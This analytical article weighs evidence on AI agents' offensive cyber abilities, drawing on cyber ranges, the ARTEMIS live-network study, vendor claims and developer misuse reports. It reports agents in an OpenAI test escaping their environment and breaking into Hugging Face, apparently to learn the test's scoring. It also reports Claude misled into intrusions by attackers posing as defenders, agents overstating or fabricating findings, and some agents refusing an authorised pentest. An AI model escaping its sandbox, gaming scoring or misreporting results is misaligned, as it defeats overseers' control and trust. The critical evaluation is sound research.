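When developers release a new model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 combines outside testing on AISI's ranges with the company's own tests. The AISI findings include completion rates, the furthest steps reached, and a description of the protection in Doing Life. They mention reused credentials but don't report results by account or type of privilege.

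The card's results also differ between ranges and tests of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On a test based on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in 221. Yet AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks. This may be because The Last Ones depends less on writing difficult exploits than on finding passwords, noticing misconfigurations and keeping track of a plan, or because the range is now too easy to separate the best models. The comparison is also less exact because AISI tested an earlier version of Opus 5 than the one in most of Anthropic's own tests.

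Anthropic also used CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attack campaigns from the security company Irregular. The scenarios are based on real incidents and include simulated employees, some more careful about security than others, and defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker. On nine of these challenges, Opus 5 had an average success rate of 33.7%, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were roughly equal on The Last Ones, so CyScenarioBench separates them better. But it differs from AISI's ranges in many ways, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the monitoring alone.

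Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes scenarios that use attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes through an attack and the conditions an attacker must meet before each step. Control of a certain account could be one of those conditions. A benchmark with this structure could show how often an agent failed because it lacked the right account rather than for some other reason. However, Anthropic's card gives only the overall success rates.

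Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards for these tests. Anthropic ran CyScenarioBench with its default protections off. UK AISI and CAISI disabled system-level safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3, to measure the most the models could do. AISI describes disabling developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests, as standard in its cyber testing. The range results therefore show what a model could do for someone who had removed or bypassed these safeguards, and the public version might refuse at the first step. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

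Range results for the newest models are scarce. As of 26 October 2026, no post listed on AISI's blog announces a range result for a model released since the start of September. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls their overall cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it has released. The card's summary supports this claim with tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, which don't measure whether an agent can navigate a company's accounts.

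Irregular worked with OpenAI on outside testing of GPT-6 Astra, which was also released in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a suite based on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On simulated network attacks, it scored 100%, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores that high leave almost no room to measure improvement, and they don't show how well either model identifies accounts. The version most people can use is more restricted than these results might suggest. OpenAI says in *path to astra* that it trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and would first open its advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers.

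One test of Astra measured privilege escalation directly. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the model found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an unprivileged account to root, the account with full control of the machine. This is technically demanding, but the agent didn't have to identify which account to target, because root is always the most powerful account on such a system.

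## Permitted tests on live networks

Professional penetration testers often work on a live network, meaning one that an organisation is using at the time. Some organisations now let AI agents do the same.

Live networks contain clutter that simulations tend to leave out, such as the accounts of employees who left years ago and devices that nobody remembers installing. They also have real users, who change passwords and notice when something breaks. Even the newest simulations lack these. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a hardened cyber range with no deliberately planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but that the range had no real users, legacy clutter or security team. AISI told the models to target the built-in administrator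 account of one domain, so the result doesn't show whether they could have identified it themselves.

Testers on a live network have no complete list of its privileged accounts, so they can check the accounts an agent reports but can't count the ones it missed.

### The ARTEMIS study

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first comprehensive comparison of AI agents and human professionals on a live network. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) identifies the network as that of Stanford's computer science department. The network had about 8,000 computers and other devices in 12 subnets, five of which testers could reach only through a private connection. Most of the machines ran Unix-based systems and only a few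 ran Windows, so the results provide little direct evidence about Active Directory.

Ten professionals took part and received $2,000 each. They started with a student-level account and could do up to ten hours of active work over four days of access. The agents had the same kind of account and worked from the same type of machine.

Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. A supervisor model keeps a task list and assigns jobs to sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models in turn as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

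The six existing agents were Codex, Claude Code, Incalmo, MAPTA and two set-ups of CyAgent. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still exploring the network. Codex stopped after 17 minutes, and CyAgent stopped in under two hours.

The rules banned destructive actions, such as deleting data or overloading services, and required testers to stay inside the 12 subnets. A member of the research team watched every agent session and could stop it, while someone from the IT department watched the network's logs. Jones writes that ARTEMIS worked "without human oversight", which is accurate only if it means nobody directed the agent. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore can't show whether an agent could do the same work unnoticed.

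Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus up to 10 points each for how hard it was to detect and to exploit. A tester who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation score instead of gaining the full score. For example, a critical weakness (8 points) that scored 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation was worth 14 points if the tester exploited it and 10.4 if the tester only confirmed it. Invalid findings scored zero, so an agent lost no points by submitting doubtful claims.

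| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring human | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest human | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The widely repeated result that ARTEMIS beat nine of ten professionals applies only to the version with several models. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten. Each version ran once, and the gap between second and third place is smaller than the value of one critical finding. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

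### Findings that involved privileged access

All ten humans found at least one critical weakness that gave system or administrator access. Both versions of ARTEMIS did too, by logging in to Dell management controllers (small computers for running a server remotely) that still accepted the factory administrator password. The version with several models also found a shared folder that would have let an intruder install a backdoor with root-level control, and a directory that anyone could read without logging in. One human tester reported that a directory with this weakness exposed 27,000 users.

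Reading that directory is account discovery on a large scale, and ARTEMIS was more thorough here than one of the best humans, who noticed a directory server and never went back to it. But the study didn't score whether the agent could tell which accounts mattered. The Dell logins don't show this either, because a factory administrator account is the same on every machine and its name is public. The study is good evidence that an agent can obtain privileged access on a live network and confirm that it works, but much weaker evidence that it can pick out privileged accounts from a long list.

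Some of the human testers' findings came closer to showing that skill. Two testers reported accounts with more rights than they should have had, including some that could act as administrator without entering a password. Neither version of ARTEMIS reported these. Another human tester found a password in a public shared folder. That finding received the study's highest detection score, 6 out of 10, while none of ARTEMIS's valid findings scored above 4.

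Lin and colleagues observed that the best humans tended to go further once they had a foothold, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted its finding and moved on. To test whether the agent lacked skill or had only overlooked things, they gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that humans had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each one at least once, and they infer that it has more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it. But the results are noisy. The agent had one attempt at each of five hint levels, and it found one weakness when told only which machine to look at but missed it with the most detailed hint.

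The research team and the university's IT staff checked the findings, but no outside party did. The team had built ARTEMIS, so it had an interest in the outcome, although the IT staff had reason to want an accurate list of what to fix. The paper lists each finding with a verdict and a severity, so readers can recalculate the severity points. They can't recalculate the full scores, because the list doesn't show whether a tester exploited each weakness or only confirmed it. They also can't recheck the verdicts, because the paper hides the addresses and the university has since fixed the weaknesses.

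### False logins

The humans submitted 71 findings, 69 of them valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, 15 of them valid. One of the seven invalid findings was a duplicate, and three others were claims of access that the checkers rejected: a default login on a remote-control device, access to a database, and reused credentials that supposedly opened several systems. ARTEMIS had rated two of these three as critical and one as high. A human tester's report of reused credentials was valid, but its severity was only medium.

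The study explains how one such mistake happened. ARTEMIS tried a default password, received the web server's "OK" status code and reported a successful login. That code means only that the server returned a page. The login had failed, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have seen immediately. ARTEMIS is supposed to reproduce its findings before submitting them, but a check that relies on the same code will repeat the mistake.

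Dos Santos saw unassisted models make similar errors on GOAD, but such errors are harder to catch on a live network. The most convincing proof of administrator access is often an action that only an administrator can take, which the owner may reasonably forbid. The agent then has to rely on weaker signs, such as a status code, and somebody has to check the target's own login records.

If an agent wrongly reports that a default password opens a critical system, the security team may have to investigate at once and perhaps take the system offline. An intruder's agent that makes the same mistake may plan its next steps around an account it doesn't control.

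### How fair the comparison was

Rigorous AppSec (2026), a security practitioner's newsletter, argues that ordinary commercial scanners already detect many, perhaps most, of the study's findings. The low detection scores support this, at least for ARTEMIS. The newsletter also questions the human baseline. The testers used a standard set of free tools, and the paper documents their skill largely through certificates and self-ratings. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old Dell server, but no human tester did, because the testers gave up when their browsers refused its outdated encryption. Rigorous AppSec says the browser problem shouldn't have stopped any skilled tester.

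These objections count more against the claim that AI agents outperform professionals than against the claim that ARTEMIS found real problems. Ten hours is also short for a human, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks. But the comparison also understates current agents, because those tested used 2025 models that are now well behind the best available.

ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5, the version that finished seventh, and $59 an hour with several models. Lin and colleagues compare these figures with $60 an hour for a human, based on an average American salary. Hiring a professional tester costs more, typically $2,000 to $2,500 a day according to a summary on Slashdot, or roughly $250 to $310 an hour for an eight-hour day.

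The cost figures for ARTEMIS cover only model fees. Rigorous AppSec points out that they exclude development, review of findings and session monitoring. If one person monitored each session, paying them $20 an hour would more than double the cost of the GPT-5 version. The agent may still be cheaper, but the study doesn't show by how much.

### A vendor's report of domain takeover

KomodoSec's blog post *From Low-Privileged User to Multiple Domain Admin Paths* describes an authorised test of the vendor's agent, AigentX, at a large, unnamed company. The agent started with an ordinary domain account and access to standard workstations. It mapped the network and proposed a plan of attack, which a human operator had to approve. After that, according to KomodoSec, it worked on its own and found several routes to domain administrator.

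The post reports different levels of proof for these routes. On the first route, the agent logged in to the server that controls the domain. On the second, it obtained a certificate for the built-in administrator, but the post doesn't report a login with it. The third item is only a weakness affecting a domain administrator's service account. The first route is the most relevant because it passed through an account that was not a domain administrator but had rights on a server where the agent could get access to a domain administrator account. If the post is accurate, the agent followed a chain of effective privilege on a real network.

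An outsider can't check this because the post includes no logs, no copy of the test report, and no count of the accounts the agent examined or wrongly identified as privileged. Human operators validated the final findings, so they may have removed false claims before publication. It's also unclear whether the operator changed the plan before approving it, or how often AigentX has failed elsewhere. KomodoSec estimates that the agent did in a few hours what might take people two weeks, but says this comparison doesn't come from the test report.

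The newer GOAD results make the story plausible, but they don't verify it. Some vendors keep records that would help. Help Net Security's *Novee infrastructure pentesting maps whether an attacker can reach your crown jewels* (2026) describes a product that gives evidence for every finding and logs the agent's full activity and reasoning. A customer could check a claim against those records, but outsiders could only if the customer or vendor published them. Novee's customers name their most important systems in advance, so reaching one doesn't show that the agent identified it as important on its own.

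### Recall without an answer key

Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, point out in *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) that it is often impossible to know every weakness in a realistic target in advance. They warn that an incomplete answer key can also distort precision, because a real weakness missing from the key looks like a false positive. They recommend that experts regularly review unmatched findings and add the real ones to the key, and that evaluators pool results from repeated runs.

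On a live network, then, recall can only mean the share of the weaknesses anyone has found so far. In the ARTEMIS study, the ten humans together found 49 different weaknesses. If each finding counts as one weakness, the better ARTEMIS version's nine valid findings are at most 18% of what existed, and the 13 found by each of the two most productive humans are at most 27%. The true figures must be lower, because the 49 don't include the one in the old Dell server. Most of the 49 were each found by only one or two people, which suggests that an eleventh tester would have found more.

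When two testers search the same network separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many privileged accounts both missed. Suppose one finds ten, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. If all the findings are valid, there are at least 14 privileged accounts. The first tester found half of the second tester's accounts. If that tester also found half of all the privileged accounts on the network, there are about 20, and both testers missed about six.

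That estimate assumes that every account was equally easy to find and that the testers' results were independent. Usually some accounts are much easier to find, so both testers find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the network had another 40 accounts that neither tester could see, the calculation would still give 20. So 20 is best treated as a rough lower bound. Even that can be too high if the testers searched different parts of the network, in which case the only certain minimum is the 14 accounts they found.

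Repeated runs of one agent are a poor substitute for independent testers because they probably share the same blind spots. Happe and Cito's six runs in 2025 kept finding the same five accounts, and judging GOAD by that overlap would have suggested that there was little left to find. An agent's failure to find a route to an administrator is also weak evidence that none exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that, in penetration tests generally, an easy success shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a real attacker would fail.

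## Developers' reports of misuse: the GTG-1002 campaign

In an authorized test, the network's owner knows about the attack and can check the agent's claims. Spies and criminals don't arrange such checks, so much of the public evidence about AI agents in real intrusions comes from the companies whose models they used. The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 and attributed to a group it calls GTG-1002.

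### What a developer can see

An agent's model usually runs on the developer's servers, while its tools run elsewhere. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic study, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report that the GTG-1002 operators ran Claude Code on a Linux machine equipped for penetration testing. When the model calls a tool, the output returns to it as text, so the developer can examine the operators' instructions, the tool calls and the tools' output.

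The developer's records are better evidence of how an agent identifies privileged accounts than the victim's logs, which don't show the agent's choice. If an agent read a table of 300 users and picked out 12, the developer could look at both the table and the 12 names.

The developer usually can't tell whether those 12 were the right ones. The table might contain job titles but not permissions, and the developer sees the victim's permission settings only if the agent read them. The evidence of logins is also second-hand, because the developer sees a tool's report of a login and not the victim's own record.

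Anthropic says it can see only the use of Claude. If the operators copied a list of accounts into another company's model or went through it by hand, Anthropic would have no record of that. The company notified the affected organisations and shared information with them, but it doesn't mention receiving their logs.

### The November 2025 report

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it, banning accounts as it found them. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions" but doesn't say exactly how many or how it validated them.

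The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. A person chose each target. Claude then did most of the work, stopping for approval before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation, before using stolen credentials to reach other systems, and before the final decision about which data to take. In its shorter public account, Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign involved perhaps four to six such critical decisions.

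The claim about privileged accounts comes from an example in the full report, headed "Database extraction operation". The example lists nine actions that Claude took over two to six hours, and a human's part, which took five to 20 minutes. Claude logged in with a stolen credential, read the tables of user accounts and extracted their details. The fourth action is "Identify high-privilege accounts". Claude then created an account to get back in later, downloaded the results, sorted them by value and wrote a summary. A human then reviewed the findings and approved what to take.

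Those four words are all the example says about how the agent identified the accounts. The report doesn't state how many accounts Claude named, how many of them were correct, or how large the tables were, and it includes no log. It's unclear whether the example describes a single intrusion. The passage just before it concerns one technology company, but a range of two to six hours suggests a typical case or a summary of several.

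How hard this step was depends on what the tables contained. If a column marked each user as an administrator or not, Claude only had to read it to identify the high-privilege accounts, and an ordinary database query could have done the same. If the tables contained only names, departments and group numbers, Claude would have had to work out what each group could do. The accounts may also have belonged to one application and had no rights on the rest of the network, in which case even a perfect list would cover only that application's administrators.

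Anthropic's shorter write-up says the attackers identified the "highest-privilege" accounts. Establishing that requires comparing the privileges of all accounts, including those that come from delegated rights. The full report supports only the weaker claim that the attackers identified some high-privilege accounts, which is much easier to do.

### Learning privilege by testing credentials

Elsewhere, the full report describes the other method from the first section, in which Claude tried its collected credentials on one service after another. Anthropic describes this as "mapping privilege levels and access boundaries without human direction".

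The company doesn't report how many credentials Claude tried, how many worked, or whether any of them belonged to an account that could control others. An agent could test 50 credentials and accurately map 50 accounts without finding one that could control others.

The phrase "without human direction" also needs qualification. According to the same section of the report, humans reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Claude may therefore have sorted the accounts while a person decided which ones were worth using, but the published text doesn't show whether this happened.

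Anthropic also warns that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Besides the credentials that didn't work, some of its important discoveries turned out to be public information. The company says the operators had to validate every result carefully. The warning is probably one of the more reliable statements in the report, because it makes Anthropic's product look worse.

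The warning applies to the claim about accounts because an agent that overstates its findings is likely to call too many accounts privileged, which lowers its precision. Anthropic doesn't make this connection or say whether anyone compared Claude's list of high-privilege accounts with the victim's records. The full report gives no error rate more specific than "frequently", and the shorter account says only that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials.

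### The 80 to 90% estimate

The most quoted figure from the report is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the full report, Anthropic says Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" and humans contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the shorter account, it says AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". Tactical work, total effort and the campaign are different quantities, and Anthropic doesn't say what it counted.

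In the report's two worked examples, Claude's share of the work depends on what is counted. In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to 20 minutes, so Claude's share of the time was between 86% and 99%. Claude took nine actions and the human took two, so its share of the actions was 82%. In the other example, which covers finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude's share of the time was again 86% to 99%, but it completed five tasks against two human actions, a share of 71%. That share rises to 88% if each task's listed parts are counted separately. Counting requests to the model would probably give a figure close to 100%, and counting the decisions to go ahead would give a very low one.

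Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns. It also points out that far more data went into the model than came out as text, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person. This is reasonable evidence that the operation was heavily automated, but weaker evidence that the model made good decisions, because an ordinary script can send requests just as fast.

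The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter account, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, but conventional hacking tools can easily reach it.

The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and later co-wrote the 2026 study, said that people had built the attackers' framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but said that it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

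Klein also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He offered this as a clue to who the attackers were, but it also suggests that somebody was usually there to start and approve tasks, since an agent that needed almost no supervision could have kept working through the night.

Even an exact figure would be weak evidence of whether the agent identified privileged accounts itself, because it averages over very different kinds of work. Scanning thousands of addresses takes a lot of activity and little judgement, while choosing which account to use may take a few seconds. The agent could have done 90% of the work even if a human had made that choice in every intrusion.

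### How the claim travelled

Other organisations left out some of the report's qualifications when they repeated it. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that Anthropic claimed breaches at 30 or more organisations, but Anthropic had described about 30 targets and a handful of successes. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) correctly reported "several" break-ins, but called the campaign the first documented case of a "fully automated cyberattack".

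MITRE later added the campaign to ATT&CK as entry C0062 and classified the claim about accounts under account discovery. The entry's wording is slightly broader than Anthropic's. Anthropic included the claim as a step in an example about databases, while MITRE refers to identifying high-privilege accounts "within compromised environments". MITRE also describes operations "at approximately 30 entities" without distinguishing targets from victims.

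| Source | Privileged accounts | Extent of the campaign | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full report | "Identify high-privilege accounts", as one step in an example | About 30 targets, a "handful" of validated intrusions | 80–90% of tactical work |
| Anthropic, shorter account | "Highest-privilege" accounts | About 30 targets, a small number of successes | 80–90% of the campaign |
| CyberScoop | Not mentioned | At least 30 breaches | Extensive, with human review throughout |
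| MITRE | High-privilege accounts "within compromised environments" | Operations at about 30 organisations | "Minimal human involvement" |

The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, repeats the claim in Anthropic's report but does not independently confirm it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists two references for the entry, both of them Anthropic texts that MITRE retrieved on 20 April 2026. In the machine-readable version, MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, every technique cites Anthropic's full report.

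The MITRE entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Anthropic's later analysis (Guru and colleagues, June 2026) counted 30 techniques for the same group, including three that MITRE's entry lacks, one of which is remote logins to other machines. Anthropic could draw on its own records of the campaign, while MITRE classified what Anthropic had published. The entry is therefore a useful index to Anthropic's report, but it would repeat any mistake in the report.

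### Researchers ask for technical evidence

Anthropic's November report contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Security companies usually publish these indicators when they report an intrusion.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized the report on LinkedIn the day after publication. In comments quoted by CyberScoop, he said the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools can detect, and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. A consultant known as Kostas T made the same complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, rating the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer quoted the researcher Daniel Card calling it "marketing guff". The outlet also said its requests for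 technical information went unanswered. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about the autonomy estimate.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but hadn't wanted to make them public. This is a plausible reason for not publishing them, since attackers could also use them to learn what defenders know. Sharing them privately may have allowed some outside organisations to check parts of the story, but none of the coverage described here names one that did and reports what it found.

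Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had hallucinated, how often humans had stepped in and how reliable the results were.

Her questions are more useful than Beaumont's for judging the claim about accounts. A network address could help a company discover that GTG-1002 had broken in, and a match would be good evidence that the campaign took place, but it wouldn't show whether Claude chose the right accounts.

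Outsiders also had trouble checking who was behind the campaign. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* said the company had not explained how it reached this conclusion, and that the Chinese embassy in the US denied involvement. Klein told CyberScoop that the evidence included overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, but he couldn't disclose all of it.

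Uren (2025) is less sceptical, accepting in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* that the speed and scale are a real benefit, at least for attackers who care more about breaking into many places than about staying hidden. This is compatible with most of the criticism, because an agent that uses ordinary tools quickly can be valuable to a spy agency even if its methods are old and a third of its claims are wrong, provided somebody checks the claims.

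### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published figures for a much larger number of cases. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts on Anthropic's service that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

The sample was not random, because the researchers chose only the banned accounts with enough detail to classify. It also excludes attackers whom Anthropic never detected and those who used other companies' models. Anthropic wrote a summary of each banned account's activity, and the researchers extracted the techniques from these summaries and matched them to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations. If a summary left out how the model chose between accounts during an intrusion, that detail couldn't appear in the data.

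Most of the activity took place before any break-in. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of all observations, and privilege escalation made up 2.4%. These figures count attempts to use the model for these purposes, and the study doesn't give how many succeeded.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed, so the higher average doesn't mean that these attackers obtained privileged accounts.

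The study's most relevant figure is an 8.9% increase in account discovery between the first and second halves of the year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, presents the increase as a sign that attackers are using AI later in their operations. It defines account discovery as "identifying valid accounts inside a compromised environment", which doesn't necessarily involve determining which accounts are privileged.

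The researchers don't state whether 8.9% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. Their wording, an 8.9% increase in "occurrences", suggests a relative change, as does their use of "percentage points" elsewhere for the growth in riskier accounts. If 20% of accounts had used Claude for account discovery in the first half, a relative rise would bring that to 21.8% in the second, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 28.9%.

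The smaller of these could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't give the underlying counts, but its other figures allow rough limits on them. It has about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, so it probably counted each technique about once per account. Account discovery isn't among the four most common techniques, and the fourth appeared in 54.9% of accounts.

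Suppose account discovery was almost that common and each half of the year had 416 accounts. A relative rise of 8.9% would then mean going from about 53% of accounts to about 57%. Two groups with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time. If account discovery was rarer, a relative rise of 8.9% would be even easier to explain by chance. A rise of 8.9 percentage points would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

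Better detection is another possible explanation. If Anthropic got better at noticing activity inside victims' networks, account discovery would appear more often in its summaries even if attackers hadn't changed what they did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the growth in riskier accounts over the year.

The study also found that attacks on Active Directory had "notably lower representation" than their importance in ordinary intrusions would suggest, although it gives no figure. Attacks on cloud infrastructure were similarly scarce. The scarcity of Active Directory attacks matters when combining the misuse reports with the laboratory tests on GOAD, because the study gives little sign that attackers commonly use Claude against that kind of network.

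One possible reason is that attackers already have good software for Active Directory, such as BloodHound, and see no need for a language model. Another is that they do this work with models they run themselves, which the models' developers can't monitor. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### New details about GTG-1002

Guru and colleagues also re-examined the November 2025 campaign and gave it the maximum risk score of 100. They attribute the score more to how the attackers connected the stages of the attack than to the number of techniques they used, which several low-risk accounts matched.

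Some of the new details concern privileged access. In one victim's cloud environment, Claude found login keys and tokens belonging to service accounts and used them to move to other systems. It also adapted when it came across unexpected service account identities. This account describes the later steps better than the first report did, because it includes the kinds of credentials and their purpose. It still doesn't show that Claude compared the service accounts and chose the most powerful, since Claude may have tried every token it found.

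The two publications differ on who controlled the final download. In the November example, "Download complete results to local system" is the sixth of Claude's autonomous actions, and the human approves the final targets only after the ninth. In the 2026 study, the final download to the attackers' machine was "human-directed", which the researchers take as a sign that the operator kept control of the decisions that mattered.

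The two accounts may describe different downloads. MITRE interprets part of the November report as Claude collecting the data on local systems before it left the network. If so, Claude could have gathered the files by itself, and a human could then have ordered the transfer. Or the November example may describe a different victim. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and a reader of only the first report could reasonably have concluded that the agent took the data without being told to.

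This affects how to interpret the identification of high-privilege accounts, which appears in the same list of autonomous actions, two places above the download. If "autonomous" in that list could include a step that a human had directed, a person may have told Claude to find the administrators. Claude would then have carried out the search, but a person would have decided that administrators were worth looking for.

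The 2026 study adds that the group compromised "critical infrastructure" targets. The November report doesn't use that term for any victim, although it lists banks and chemical manufacturers among the targets. The study, which Klein co-wrote, doesn't identify the victims either, so the new details remain the same company's reported results.

### Privileged accounts in Anthropic's later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved privileged access, and the report gives indicators of compromise for some of these.

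In one case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic says the operators in this group often gave the AI general goals and let it work out the details of each network. But Anthropic doesn't describe the steps in this case, so the AI may have found a way from developer to administrator rights by itself, or the token may have led there directly. In another case in the same group, an attacker used Claude to help create privileged tokens at a software company, which is a different task from recognising which existing accounts are privileged.

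In a third case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used stolen credentials to get into a North African government's technology authority, took over the central account server and copied the full credential database. An intruder who controls that server can probably reach most of the accounts it manages, and so has little need to identify the valuable ones first. The server is also an obvious target for any experienced attacker.

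Anthropic places this group in the middle of its range of autonomy, where Claude carried out operations and a human made each targeting decision. It places the ShinyHunters cases at the more autonomous end. The company says that humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results in all the cases, and that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

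The Russian case has some outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on a method the same group used to deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. That report does not cover the account server, but GTG-1002 has no comparable second source.

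## Forensic reconstruction: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left the test environment, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and gained administrator rights in its Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face, OpenAI and several outsiders each held records of the intrusion, so readers can compare them, whereas almost all the public evidence about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic.

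### Who held which records

Hugging Face had its own platform logs. While stopping the intrusion, it also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, including their reasoning, and the messages they had sent one another. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined many of these transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

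A security company also collected some evidence independently of those involved. The agents had stored tools and stolen files in public Hugging Face repositories, and the company's monitoring system found two of these repositories. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the company writes that it retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it had catalogued.

Stolen credentials connect the two main sets of records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised at that point that the two companies were investigating the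 same incident.

The match is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion, because each company found its half separately. It doesn't show how much control the agents gained.

### What each disclosure corrected

The public account changed several times in six weeks. Hugging Face described an autonomous agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) but didn't know which model ran it. Eleven days later, the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a detailed timeline. In late August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presented the outside researchers' findings.

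| Date | Disclosure | What it added or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | First notice from Hugging Face | An AI system had taken credentials and entered several internal clusters over a weekend |
| 21 July | First statement from OpenAI | The models were OpenAI's own and had been taking a test |
| 27 July | Timeline from Hugging Face | The campaign ran from 9 to 13 July, and the agents accessed five customer datasets |
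| 26 August | Technical report from OpenAI | Two models took part, and agents shared credentials with one another |
| 26 August | Review by METR and Redwood | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked |

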